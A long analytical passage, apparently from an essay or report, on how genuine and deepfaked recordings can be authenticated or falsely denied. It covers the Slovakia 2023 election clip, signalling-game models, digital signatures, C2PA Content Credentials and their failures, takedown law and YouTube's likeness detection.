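A forged recording can also mislead people before the victim hears of it. Two days before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023, an AI-generated clip circulated in which the journalist Monika Tódová and Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss buying votes. The International Press Institute (IPI) and the German newspaper taz reconstructed what happened. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posted the clip at 12:05 pm. Tódová received a link to it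 at about 3:20 pm, and her newspaper, Deník N, called it a hoax at 3:58 pm. The police warned the public of manipulated recordings at 4:41 pm, and AFP published a longer analysis at 9:51 pm. A legal ban on election coverage had begun that morning.

Tódová's side answered within an hour of learning of the clip, nearly four hours after Harabin's post. Ján Hargaš, who handled disinformation attacks for Progressive Slovakia, told the reporters that the damage happens within hours while the response takes days. Facebook labelled the clip as fake but left it up, and prosecutors refused in January 2024 to investigate. Šimečka's party finished about five points behind the winner. The reconstruction does not show how many people believed the clip or whether it changed the result. It is evidence of how slowly a true denial spreads, not of how often audiences reject one.

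Someone in Tódová's position cannot produce an original recording of a conversation that never took place, so she may have to rely on a third party to show that the clip is false. But Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) note in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that experts have in many cases failed to reach a firm conclusion about disputed images, audio or video.

### Three ways to discourage false denial

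An authority can do little about how badly a guilty person wants to escape. It can make a false denial more likely to be exposed, make the consequences of exposure worse, or reduce the share of fakes among the recordings it vouches for. Goldstein and Lohn propose similar remedies: norms against such lies, technology for verifying where content came from, and a public better able to judge it. They found no single measure that would be enough.

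Signalling games model what a listener can infer from a speaker who may be lying, and they treat the penalty for lying separately from the chance of being caught. In the simplest models, which economists call cheap talk, lying carries no penalty and can't be detected. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) contrasts these with a model by the economist Navin Kartik, in which lying carries a penalty but still can't be detected, and then adds a detector that sometimes produces evidence of a lie. The mayor's calculation includes both the penalty and the chance of being caught. *L* matters only if *q* is above zero, so even a severe penalty won't deter a false denial that nobody can ever prove false.

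A small increase in the chance of exposing a lie may achieve nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Ederer and Min, 2022) models a speaker who tries to persuade a listener able to detect some lies. As detection improves from a low level, the speaker lies more often, partly because a claim becomes more credible if a detector could have exposed it and did not. Neither side ends up better or worse off until the chance of detection is high enough, when the speaker starts to lose and the listener to gain.

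The effect appears in the example of 100 recordings, 10 of them fake, where everyone issues a denial. If an examiner disproves half of the false denials, 45 false ones remain beside the 10 true ones, so a surviving denial has an 18% chance of being true instead of 10%, which helps the 45 liars who weren't caught. Ederer and Min's speaker differs from the mayor, because in such models the speaker commits in advance to a rule about when to lie. But their result is a reason not to assume that even a weak detector will discourage liars.

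Speed matters as much as accuracy. The German findings would have been more useful to Slovenian voters on 20 March than a more confident report in July. An authority can gain time by securing the original file and recording device before anyone disputes the recording. It can also gain time by asking the person who denies the recording to say exactly what is false. If the mayor has to say either "I never said it" or "someone cut out my refusal", evidence can prove him wrong.

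Harsher penalties for falsely denying a real recording could include lost office, lost votes or, in litigation, sanctions from a judge. But an innocent person may fear these penalties too, because an examiner can wrongly "disprove" a true denial. Suppose 10 of 100 recordings are fake, and the threat of punishment silences half the victims of forgery while 30% of guilty subjects still deny. There would then be 5 true denials instead of 10, alongside 27 false ones. The chance that a denied recording is fake would fall from 27% to 16%, making honest denials less believable. An authority should therefore punish a failed denial only if the person knew that the recording was real.

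Reducing the share of fakes works even if every guilty person denies. Suppose a newspaper checks recordings so carefully that only 2 in 100 of those it publishes are fake, and its readers know this. If everyone denies, a denial doesn't change the 2% chance that the recording is fake. Under the assumptions behind the table, with a 10% chance of exposure, only about 12% of guilty subjects would find it worth denying a recording the newspaper published. The newspaper can keep fakes this rare only by rejecting recordings it cannot verify, including some real ones.

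Recordings that newspapers reject go into a pool where fakes are more common, so they become easier to deny. Signed credentials could make unsigned files easier to deny in the same way. A careful newspaper would be most likely to turn away a recording like the mayor video, which arrived without metadata and from a source who will not be named.

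## Self-attestation by makers, publishers and subjects

A newspaper vouches for the video of the mayor by publishing it, and the mayor may respond by calling it fake. Both are self-attestation, because both the newspaper and the mayor have a stake in the recording. But the newspaper chose to release the video and could decide beforehand what it would stand behind, while the mayor has to respond to something somebody else released. Cryptography can show exactly which file the newspaper vouched for, but not whether the mayor is telling the truth.

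### How a publisher signs a file

Copies of a news video soon circulate far from the newspaper's website, and anyone can put its logo on a clip it never published. A digital signature lets viewers check a copy without asking the newspaper. It works in four steps:

1. The newspaper's software computes the video file's hash, the short code that changes whenever the file does. One common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.
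2. The software combines the code with the newspaper's private key, a number that the newspaper keeps secret. The result is the signature.
3. The newspaper publishes the video, the signature and a public key, which matches the private key but does not reveal it.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash of its own copy and uses the public key to check that hash against the signature.

This example uses small numbers to show how signing works in RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. The newspaper multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. Its public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. Suppose the video's hash is 4. The newspaper raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. A viewer raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone has edited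 the viewer's copy so that its hash is 5, the check fails. A forger needs the private key to sign the edited file. He could work it out here because 33 is easy to factor, but real RSA keys use a number more than 600 digits long, which nobody can yet factor.

*C2PA & CAWG* (Perry and Scouten, 2025) describes two signatures that Content Credentials, the signed provenance data defined by the C2PA standard, can carry. The first comes from the camera or software that produced the file and covers a list of opt-in statements, such as which device took the picture and what edits followed, along with a hash that ties the list to the file. An optional second signature identifies a person or organisation, such as a news outlet. A video can therefore have a valid signature from an editing program without one that identifies a person or organisation.

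### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes. To conclude that the newspaper did so, a viewer must also know that the public key belongs to the newspaper, which certificates and trust lists are meant to establish, and that nobody has stolen the private key. The signature is still valid if someone steals the key, misuses the signing software or tampers with a file as the software creates it, all of which Perry and Scouten list as threats to the system.

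A signature is tied to a file's exact bytes. When a platform compresses a video, the hash changes and the original signature no longer matches, even if the two versions look identical. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of forgery.

A signature does not prove when someone made a file. To get a time stamp, the signer can send the file's hash to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result. The Content Authenticity Initiative, in *Trust lists*, compares this service to a notary. The time stamp shows only that the file existed by then, but that is enough to show that a video stamped in 2019 did not come from a generator released in 2025.

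If the newspaper signs the mayor video, readers can tell its copy from a doctored one that the mayor's allies might circulate to discredit it. The newspaper also cannot deny that it published the clip. But because the clip came from an anonymous source, the signature is only as good as evidence of authenticity as the checks the newspaper made before signing. If the newspaper mistakes the deepfake for a real video and signs it, the signature is just as valid.

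A government press office might sign its video of a minister's speech. If someone circulates a fake version in which the minister announces that the banks will close, the office can release the signed recording for comparison. But the signature does not show that the recording is complete, because the office could cut out an awkward answer and still validly sign the misleading video. A newspaper that signs a fake risks losing its readers' trust if a rival exposes it. A press office that leaves something out has less to fear, because exposure usually requires someone else to have recorded the speech.

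### Why a confirmation is worth more than a denial

A person's confirmation of a damaging recording is stronger evidence than a denial, because confirming it harms them and someone who never said the words has almost no reason to accept that harm. Suppose one person in five confirms a genuine damaging recording, one victim in 100 confirms a forged one, and everyone else issues a denial. A confirmation is then 20 times as likely for a genuine recording as for a fake, while a denial is only about 1.2 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine recording. If one recording in ten is fake, a confirmation lowers the chance that this one is fake to about 0.6%, while a denial raises it to only about 12%.

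A subject's statement about a video is more credible when it goes against his own interest. When a candidate confirms a video of himself pulling a child from a river, he gains by it, so his confirmation is weak evidence. If he says that the video is fake and he was never there, people should believe him.

Confirmations are not always reliable either. Innocent people sometimes confess under pressure, and an aide may take the blame for a superior. A confirmation may also settle only where the recording came from, as when a mayor says, "That is my voice, but I was joking."

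### Do people know best what they said?

The best argument for letting subjects decide is that they know better than anyone what they said. A mayor knows firsthand whether he made the remarks in a recording, unlike an editor or forensic examiner who wasn't there. The argument depends on his memory, knowledge of the occasion and honesty.

Memory is reliable enough for some claims. A mayor who has never taken a bribe can be sure of that without remembering every meeting. But people tend to remember the gist of a conversation better than its wording, and a forger can exploit this by changing a few words in a genuine recording. A mayor who gave 200 speeches last year may honestly deny a promise he made in one of them, or accept a sentence he never spoke because it sounds like him.

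The mayor's knowledge of the occasion is more useful, because other people can check it. He can say whether he has ever been in that office, who else was there and whether he owns that jacket. An innocent mayor may still struggle, since a meeting that never happened has no date. Proof that he was in another city on Tuesday helps him only if someone claims that the video was filmed on Tuesday. A newspaper that publishes the clip should say when and where it believes the meeting took place, so that he has something to disprove. Anyone else who was at the meeting knows as much about it as the mayor does and may have less reason to lie.

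The case for letting subjects declare media authentic is weak because it assumes they are honest. A mayor who was recorded taking a bribe remembers the bribe and the room, which helps him choose a denial that is hard to disprove. The denial may also come from a spokesman who was not at the meeting and can only repeat what the mayor told him. Reporters have good reason to question the subject first and in detail, but a subject who knows the answer is not qualified to settle the matter if he also has a strong reason to hide it.

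### The selective signer

Suppose a mayor's office signs every video it posts, including speeches, school visits and ribbon cuttings. After a year, the mayor tells voters that his genuine videos carry a signature and that they should treat any video without one as fake.

The mayor decides which videos to sign. He would not sign a real video of himself taking a bribe or a deepfake of it, so the missing signature on a leaked clip is no evidence of whether the clip is genuine. But voters who have checked dozens of signed videos and found every one genuine may start to think that a signature is what makes a video genuine.

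Signing can also turn an edited version into the official one. If the mayor's office signs three minutes of a 20-minute interview and a guest leaks the rest, the mayor can point out that only his version is signed.

A missing signature is informative only when the signer cannot choose what to leave out. A city could install a fixed camera in the council chamber that signs every session in numbered one-minute segments, with an independent clerk holding the key and publishing the hashes that evening. A missing segment would be obvious, and a forged clip of the meeting would not match the record. This would protect an honest mayor from fakes of his public remarks, but it would not cover conversations in private offices, where people tend to discuss bribes.

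### Who can vouch for the mayor video

In the genuine case, the employee who leaked the video could best vouch for it, but signing it in her own name would identify her. Perry and Scouten describe a proposal, still under discussion in November 2025, that might help. Software would create a separate pair of keys for each file and keep a private record of which private key belonged to it. She could later prove that she had made this file without revealing any others she had made. She would have to keep the original, and an examiner would have to match it to the newspaper's copy, which has lost its metadata.

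A forger could also sign his deepfake. He can create keys for free, and a signature from an unknown person is no more trustworthy than an anonymous letter.

A mayor who truthfully denies that a meeting took place can safely open his diary, hand over his phone's location history and ask everyone said to have been there to speak freely. A mayor who is lying would risk exposure by doing the same, so such an offer is better evidence than the denial itself.

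### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

Some rules require action on a subject's statement before anyone has tested it. In the United States, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has required platforms since 19 May 2026 to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person shown, or an authorised representative, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the image was published without consent.

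The duty applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It does not apply to email, broadband providers or most sites that publish content they select themselves. A newspaper's website would normally be exempt, but its posts on social media would not.

A removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not have to say whether the intimate image is real. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, says the duty covers both genuine and AI-made images. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) raises a doubt about this, because the criminal part of the law names "digital forgeries" separately and the removal part does not. The FTC's reading seems better, since the law defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate image.

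The case for acting on the subject's word is strong for sexually explicit images. Miers's critical essay *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) recounts how classmates used "nudify" software in 2023 to make explicit images of two high school students from their social media photos. A forensic report a month later would have been little use to them. Such images do harm even when viewers know they are fake, and the public loses little when a platform removes a genuine one. Wrongly removing an image therefore usually does much less harm than wrongly leaving it up, so a platform can reasonably act on weak evidence.

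The law's safeguards against false removal requests are weak. The removal section sets no penalty for making one. The law protects platforms from liability when they remove material in good faith because its publication appears unlawful, even if it turns out to be lawful. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service object that the person who posted the image can't challenge the decision.

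Failing to remove an image can cost a platform $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. If wrongly removing a post cost $50 in staff time and annoyed users, and every wrongful refusal led to the full penalty, removal would be cheaper whenever a request had more than about a 0.1% chance of being valid. If only one wrongful refusal in 100 led to the full penalty, the threshold would be only about 9%. The law firm Latham & Watkins advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful.

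The mayor video is not an intimate image, so the law gives the mayor no right to have either version removed. If the leak showed him in bed with the contractor, a platform would have to remove it, even if it were genuine and revealed a conflict of interest. The law's criminal offences against publishing intimate images of adults do not apply to matters of public concern, but the removal duty has no such exception. Removal may be right, because reporters can describe the affair without showing the video, but it lets the subject remove evidence.

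Copyright law lets people sue over false takedown notices but gives them limited protection. In September 2023, a public access television station in Waltham, Massachusetts, sent YouTube notices about 15 videos by Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists who posted excerpts from city government meetings. YouTube removed the videos and temporarily disabled the group's account days before a local election. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court accepted the station's subjective belief that the clips infringed its copyright, and that the ruling protects such a belief even when it is unreasonable. Gedlu works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents Channel 781 and plans to appeal. Nobody claimed the footage was fake, but a false claim that a video is AI-generated could exploit the same incentives.

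### Likeness claims on platforms

YouTube's likeness detection tool covers far more than intimate images. A user enrols with a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube then scans each new upload once for that face. The user can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove videos made or altered with AI. In March 2026, YouTube opened the tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*). *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it became available in May to creators aged 18 and over, although not in every country. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the tool now covers voices too.

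YouTube's system could be very valuable to an innocent mayor, who might learn of a deepfake soon after it is uploaded, before a reporter calls. The ID check keeps out impostors by proving that the person complaining is the mayor, but it doesn't stop the mayor himself from lying.

YouTube does not remove genuine footage under its privacy policies, so a guilty mayor would have to persuade the company that the leaked video is synthetic. Its reviewers would have the same compressed, anonymous clip as the newspaper. Rijo (2026) explains in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that a likeness claim can block a video completely. Uploaders can dispute the claim by saying that nobody altered the content or made it with AI, but a forger can say the same thing. When YouTube announced this option in August 2026, it gave no time limit for reviewing disputes and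 did not say how many succeed.

YouTube told Axios in March 2026 that creators had asked to remove relatively few videos, and that most matches were harmless or even good for their business (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). This early experience was reassuring, but creators often benefit when other people share their faces, unlike a politician in a leaked video. YouTube also declined to say who was in the political pilot, so outsiders cannot easily check whether those users behave differently.

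Congress may extend removal rights through the NO FAKES Act, which YouTube supports. The bill would create a federal right over digital copies of a person's face and voice and require platforms to act quickly on requests. According to AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube AI Policy 2026* (2026), a Senate committee approved it in June 2026, but it was not law as of August. The bill could cover the forged mayor video, which the current law on intimate images does not cover. Fast removal would help an innocent mayor, but a guilty one could also request the removal of a genuine video.

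If YouTube removes the genuine video, the mayor can also tell reporters that the platform took it down as a deepfake, which would make his own claim look like an independent finding. Platforms could make this harder by stating, in place of a blocked video, that the person shown asked for its removal and whether anyone has examined the recording.

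## Third-party certification by signed credentials and trust lists

A certification scheme relies on an outsider's word instead of the mayor's or the newspaper's. The main scheme for media files, run by C2PA, approves the cameras, programs and websites that write or read signed provenance data, and the companies that issue certificates for them, but nobody in the scheme examines the pictures themselves.

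### One photograph, from camera to screen

Suppose a newspaper photographer sees the mayor having dinner with the contractor a week before the city awards the contract. She takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials.

The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. In the example in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, these include information about the camera, a thumbnail and hashes of the image. The standard lists 20 kinds of assertion, and every credential must contain at least a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hash that ties the credential to that file. The camera then lists the assertions in a record called the claim and signs it with a private key. C2PA calls the whole package a manifest, and the camera embeds it in the picture file.

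A certificate connects that key to a product, in this case a camera model. An issuing company signs the certificate, and C2PA's trust list names the issuers that checking software should accept. The certificate also records an assurance level, currently 1 or 2, which reflects how well the product protects its keys and signing process. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that an individual device may get a lower level than its model is capable of.

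The picture needs a time stamp so that people can check it years later, because certificates expire. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for companies that certify time-stamping services. If the restaurant has no phone signal, the camera can sign the picture anyway and add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired by then.

The picture editor crops a waiter out of the photo. If the editing program supports the standard, it checks the camera's credential and records the result. It then writes a new credential that lists the original photo as a "parent ingredient" and records the crop, and signs it with its own key.

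The camera's hash matches the original file, but the newspaper publishes the cropped one, so the reader has to trust the editing program's record that the camera's credential was sound when the program opened the original. She would need the original to check this herself, as C2PA's *FAQs* explain, so the newspaper should keep it in case the mayor disputes the picture.

If the editor had used a program that does not support the standard, the newspaper could still sign the cropped picture, but no signed record would link it to the camera. C2PA considers it reasonable to trust such a file based on its latest signer.

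The newspaper can also use a second certificate to add the optional signature that names it. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, keeps a list of verified publishers. It checks that they publish journalism but doesn't judge whether that journalism is good or true. It says a publisher's certificate costs hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year.

Finally, software on the reader's phone repeats the calculations, traces the certificate back to the trust list and displays the result. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) describes the steps in one Android app. The user presses and holds the picture, taps Info and finds the heading "How this was made". The panel shows the file's history but not whether the picture is real, and a reader who never opens it learns nothing from the credential.

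### Who makes each decision

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| What a credential can contain | C2PA's technical working group |
| Whether a camera, program or checking tool conforms | C2PA's conformance task force |
| Which companies may issue certificates | C2PA, under its certificate policy |
| Whether a particular product or device gets a certificate | The certificate issuer |
| What the product records about a picture | The product's maker, within C2PA's rules |
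| Which signers to accept, and what to tell the viewer | The maker of the checking software |

None of these people was in the restaurant. The photographer was, but C2PA's core standard leaves out the names of people and organisations to protect privacy. It leaves them to extensions such as the newspaper's second certificate.

A steering committee has the final say over the scheme. In July 2026 its members were Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Publicis Groupe, Sony and Truepic, according to IPTC. These organisations have no obvious interest in whether a particular mayor took a bribe, and a disputed recording needs that kind of independence most. But several of them make products that the programme judges, so the companies setting standards for phones and cameras include some that must meet them. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* notes that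 Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher assurance level and that one of the task force's three co-chairs came from Google. That isn't evidence of favouritism.

C2PA opened the conformance programme in June 2025. An applicant signs a legal agreement, sends in diagrams and documents describing the product's security, and answers questions from the programme's staff. At first C2PA relied largely on what applicants told it. Scott Perry, who helped design the programme, said shortly before the launch that "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable", according to Trust over IP's summary of his talk, *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). C2PA planned to add independent checks later.

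C2PA was still developing those checks in 2026. In Digimarc's webinar *Beyond the spec* that year, Dom Guinard of the certificate issuer SSL.com said that C2PA was trying to strengthen the programme, possibly with audits like those for the companies that certify websites. C2PA describes a pass as an independent signal that a product follows the standard. The signal is independent in that C2PA did not make the product, but a judgement based on the maker's own documents is weaker evidence than a laboratory test.

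According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Products outside the programme can still attach credentials, but only their makers vouch that they follow the standard.

C2PA did not publish a matching count of issuers in that guidance, but there are at least three. *The C2PA Trust Layer in 2026* (Wondrasek, 2026) names DigiCert and SSL.com, and *Tauth Labs Certified to Combat AI Fakes with C2PA Credentials* (BriefGlance, 2026) reports that Tauth Labs joined in January 2026. The live list may well be longer.

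Apple has built its own system, called Reference Image, which it announced in September 2026 as a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the mode signs pixel data at the camera's sensor, then Apple's servers develop the picture and Apple signs the result. Apple alone therefore vouches for the phone, the processing and the signature. Viewers now have two sets of authorities to understand, and neither can establish what the people in a picture were doing.

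### What a trusted credential proves

C2PA's approval covers a product and, through the certificate, its signing key. A trusted credential from the camera is good evidence against the mayor if he says that AI generated the restaurant picture, but it is irrelevant if he says that the contractor sat down uninvited, because the camera would have signed the picture either way.

People in the news business have confused the two. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a World Privacy Forum report, describes a media company that announced it had verified a video using a process that included Content Credentials. The company later had to issue a correction because a social media user had edited in parts of an older, unrelated video.

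The details in a credential also need checking, because a camera whose clock is wrong can sign the wrong time. Researchers have produced validly signed files with inaccurate times and locations. If the mayor could prove he was abroad at the hour recorded in the file, the newspaper would have to check whether the camera's clock was right before deciding that the picture was false.

### From the interim list to the official one

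In its early years, C2PA had an interim trust list. Its public checking website, Verify, used the list to determine which signers to show as known. Guinard said that certificates were fairly easy to get then, and that critics complained people could impersonate a tool or organisation.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. Issuers on the official list must meet a published certificate policy. They may give full signing certificates only to products that have passed the conformance programme, as SSL.com explains in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. The new system also identifies tools separately from the people who use them. A news publisher that once signed files in its own name now signs them with an approved tool and adds its name through the second certificate.

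C2PA says that if someone signed a picture while an interim-list certificate was in force, the credential will always count as valid under the old trust model. But makers of checking software don't have to honour that model, and those who use both lists must show which one a signer comes from. The same photograph could therefore come up as trusted, with a note about its age, in one program and as the work of an unknown signer in another, and anyone who wanted to discredit it could cite the worse result. This could affect working photographers, because IPTC reports that Leica and Nikon built credentials into cameras using older versions of the standard.

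In early 2026, the official Verify website still used the interim trust list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which said C2PA would switch the site to the new list at some point.

The words on the screen matter because few viewers will know any of this history. In an older version of Verify, a signer missing from the list produced a message that the credential was "issued by an unknown source". C2PA's 2026 guidance describes three results:

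- **Trusted:** the credential is intact and the signer is on the trust list.
- **Valid:** the credential is intact, but the signer may not be on the list.
- **No Content Credentials found:** the file never had a credential, or has lost it.

"Valid" is a poor word for the middle result because it would cover even a signature made with a home-made certificate. The security researcher Neal Krawetz demonstrated the problem with a forged credential that carried the camera maker Leica's correct address. According to Wondrasek, every checking tool reported that the signatures were correct, and only the site that consulted a trust list warned that the source was unknown.

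Warnings about unknown signers can also do harm. A researcher who used Content Credentials on an election observation mission told the World Privacy Forum that these warnings would confuse people and make them distrust genuine material. A plain message such as "This file has not changed since it was signed, but we don't know who signed it" might avoid both mistakes.

### Failures, and what the scheme does about them

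#### Nikon's revoked certificates

After the Z6 III signed an AI image, Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked every certificate for the model. The revocation also invalidated the credentials of genuine pictures signed with those certificates. Nikon told users that the credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance", Wondrasek reports.

If the restaurant picture came from that camera, the mayor could truthfully say that the manufacturer had withdrawn its credential. The withdrawal would show nothing about whether the dinner took place, but the newspaper would have to rely on the photographer's testimony and the original file instead.

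Revocation also works only if the verification software checks for it. According to Wondrasek, the tools available in March 2026, including a widely used open-source one, did not check by default. Pictures signed with Nikon's revoked certificates failed verification only when someone turned the revocation check on. The photographer who had exposed the flaw asked the open-source tool's developers to change the default.

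C2PA recommends that a credential include a record of whether its certificate was in good standing. It also relies on time stamps, which let a checker confirm that someone signed a picture before the certificate expired or the issuer revoked it. This works well when a certificate expires, but badly when a camera has had a flaw from the start, because forgers could have used the flaw before anyone reported it, and their pictures would also have early time stamps. Accepting the camera's older pictures would let in any forgeries among them, while rejecting them all would also discredit the work of honest photographers.

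#### Credentials lost on upload

A more ordinary failure occurs when a platform strips the credential from a signed picture during upload. Speakers in the Digimarc webinar said that X strips credentials and LinkedIn keeps them. C2PA addresses this by storing a copy of the credential elsewhere. An invisible watermark in the picture can carry an identifier that leads to the copy, or software can compute a fingerprint from the picture's appearance and search for a match.

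Digimarc, which sells watermarks, demonstrated a browser extension that recovered the credential of a picture on X. But recovery works only if someone stored a copy beforehand and the viewer has the right tool. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprints give only probable matches. It recommends that a person review those matches. Tony Rodriguez, Digimarc's chief technology officer, said that a watermark may not survive heavy AI editing because the software regenerates the pixels.

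#### Compromised devices

In August 2026, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image with a credential identifying it as an unedited photo from the Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest assurance level. In both this case and the Nikon case, nobody broke the cryptography, but the product signed something it should not have. C2PA's *FAQs* are therefore too reassuring when they describe faking a credential as infeasible because it would require breaking today's cryptography.

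The scheme can respond by tightening its security requirements, refusing certificates to devices that fail a check, or revoking certificates. Revocation is harder when each picture has its own certificate. Google gives every Pixel 10 photo a separate key so that nobody, including Google, can use the credentials to link a person's pictures (Google, 2025). This helps protect leakers, but it also prevents investigators from using one exposed forgery's credentials to find others signed on the same phone.

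A credential from an approved phone is still strong evidence that a casual forger did not fake the media. It is weaker evidence against forgery by an opponent with skill, money and a motive to ruin the mayor, and an innocent mayor has most reason to fear that kind of forger.

### The privacy critique

The World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit research group, objects more to what genuine credentials may reveal and who controls them than to forged ones. A credential can contain the time and exact location at which a picture was taken, and the device used. Software that handles the picture can read all of this, including details that an ordinary viewer never sees. Products often record these details automatically, so a person may disclose more than she realises.

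C2PA responds that credentials are opt-in. It tells product makers in its guidance to explain what they collect and get the creator's consent, and its standard allows sensitive details such as location to be removed later. The Forum points out that nobody can remove the record of actions, such as crops and colour changes, and that removing anything else leaves a note that something was removed. More importantly, C2PA cannot force every product maker to follow its guidance on consent.

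In its own analysis of possible harms, C2PA warns that governments could use the digital certificates they issue to citizens "to enforce suppression of speech or to persecute journalists". It removed assertions about identified people from the core standard in January 2024, but a separate working group took them up a month later. That group's specification accepts several forms of identification, including government documents and social media accounts. Photographers can decline to use it unless an employer, a platform or a government requires it for publication.

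The Forum also criticised how C2PA decided whom to trust. As of July 2025, the Forum found little public information about the tests or the people who managed the lists. It had not reviewed the conformance programme, which had only just opened. By September 2025, C2PA had published a certificate policy, security requirements and a list of approved products, and it says that any issuer that meets the requirements can join. These documents answer much of the complaint about secrecy, but product makers still run the scheme.

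Companies that make signing equipment can also control who uses it. According to the World Privacy Forum, one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, which would also need a separate licence. A freelance photographer could then take a picture as truthful as an agency photographer's but be unable to sign it.

### What happens to unsigned recordings

The Forum's broadest worry is that people will distrust a recording because it lacks a credential. Some supporters of the scheme want them to. IPTC hopes that in future the absence of C2PA data will be "signal enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy". C2PA advises people to be cautious about files with missing or invalid credentials, although it accepts that platforms routinely remove credentials.

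Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 items in circulation are fake, and that 60% of the genuine items and 2% of the fakes have a trusted credential. Then 540 genuine items and 2 fakes have a credential, while 360 genuine items and 98 fakes don't. An item without one has a 21% chance of being fake, compared with 10% for an item that hasn't been checked.

If the share of genuine items with a credential rises to 95%, only 45 genuine items remain unsigned, alongside the same 98 fakes. An unsigned item then has a 69% chance of being fake. Those 45 items look more suspect only because more of the other genuine items now have credentials.

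In both cases, a signed item has less than a 0.4% chance of being fake. That figure depends on how hard it is to get a fake signed. If attacks on cameras and phones became common enough for 20% of fakes to carry a trusted credential, the chance that a signed item is fake would rise to 3.6% with 60% of genuine items signed.

The change from 21% to 69% could alter decisions. The editor who needs a 75% chance that a video is genuine might accept an unsigned one at first, when the chance is 79%, but would reject it once signing became almost universal and the chance fell to 31%. The auditor who needs only 20% would go ahead in both cases. Wide use of credentials would thus do the most harm to unsigned recordings where people demand strong evidence before acting.

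These percentages describe all media together, so applying them to leaks would be a mistake. Most genuine holiday photos might have credentials one day, but people who leak recordings have good reason to remove them. Suppose that only 5% of genuine leaks are signed and the other figures stay the same. Of 1,000 leaks, 855 genuine ones and 98 fakes are then unsigned, so an unsigned leak has a 10.3% chance of being fake, compared with 10% for leaks in general. The missing credential is almost worthless as evidence that a leak is fake. The relevant figure is how often genuine recordings of that kind have a credential, but a guilty mayor has every reason to quote the figure for all media instead.

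A bystander who films a police beating may have an older phone that cannot sign footage. If the police in her country search for people who film them, she may also be wise to turn signing off. The researcher on the election observation mission warned that metadata could identify a particular phone and its owner, exposing people to persecution.

Credentials could still help many such people. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that his human rights organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy recording about 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. He and his colleagues wanted every camera to have a mode that could prove disputed footage was real, and he welcomes Apple's decision to build one. The benefit goes to people who have the right phone and can safely use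 it. If viewers come to expect such proof, people without it may find it harder to be believed than before.

The employee who leaked the mayor video might be able to do both if her phone had signed the original. She could give that file to a reporter in private, and the newspaper could check the credential, publish a copy without it and report what it had found. Readers would be relying on the newspaper's word, but the newspaper would have better grounds for giving it. Durable credentials make this riskier for her, because a watermark designed to survive compression might also remain in the published copy after the newspaper removes the credential. C2PA leaves privacy policy to whoever runs the repository that holds the matching record.

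The newspaper's copy has no credential, and checking software would report "No Content Credentials found" for both the genuine video and the deepfake. If the employee produced a signed original, the mayor could no longer simply say that AI had made it. He would have to claim that she had tampered with the phone or filmed a screen, and an examiner who had the phone could look for signs of either.

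## Examination by viewers, forensic experts and software

If the leaker never produces her phone or the original file, the newspaper has only 40 seconds of compressed video to go on. Viewers, forensic experts and software can all assess it. None of them has as much at stake as the mayor, so their assessments should count for more than his if they can tell a real recording from a fake.

### How well viewers do

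Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the mayor's case in *DF26*. They collected 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, and used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 imitations. Each clip lasted five seconds and had no sound. Viewers recognised 76.0% of the real clips as real, but only 52.6% of the fakes as fake, little better than chance. Viewers caught more of the fakes in two other recent collections, 74.5% and 69.8%.

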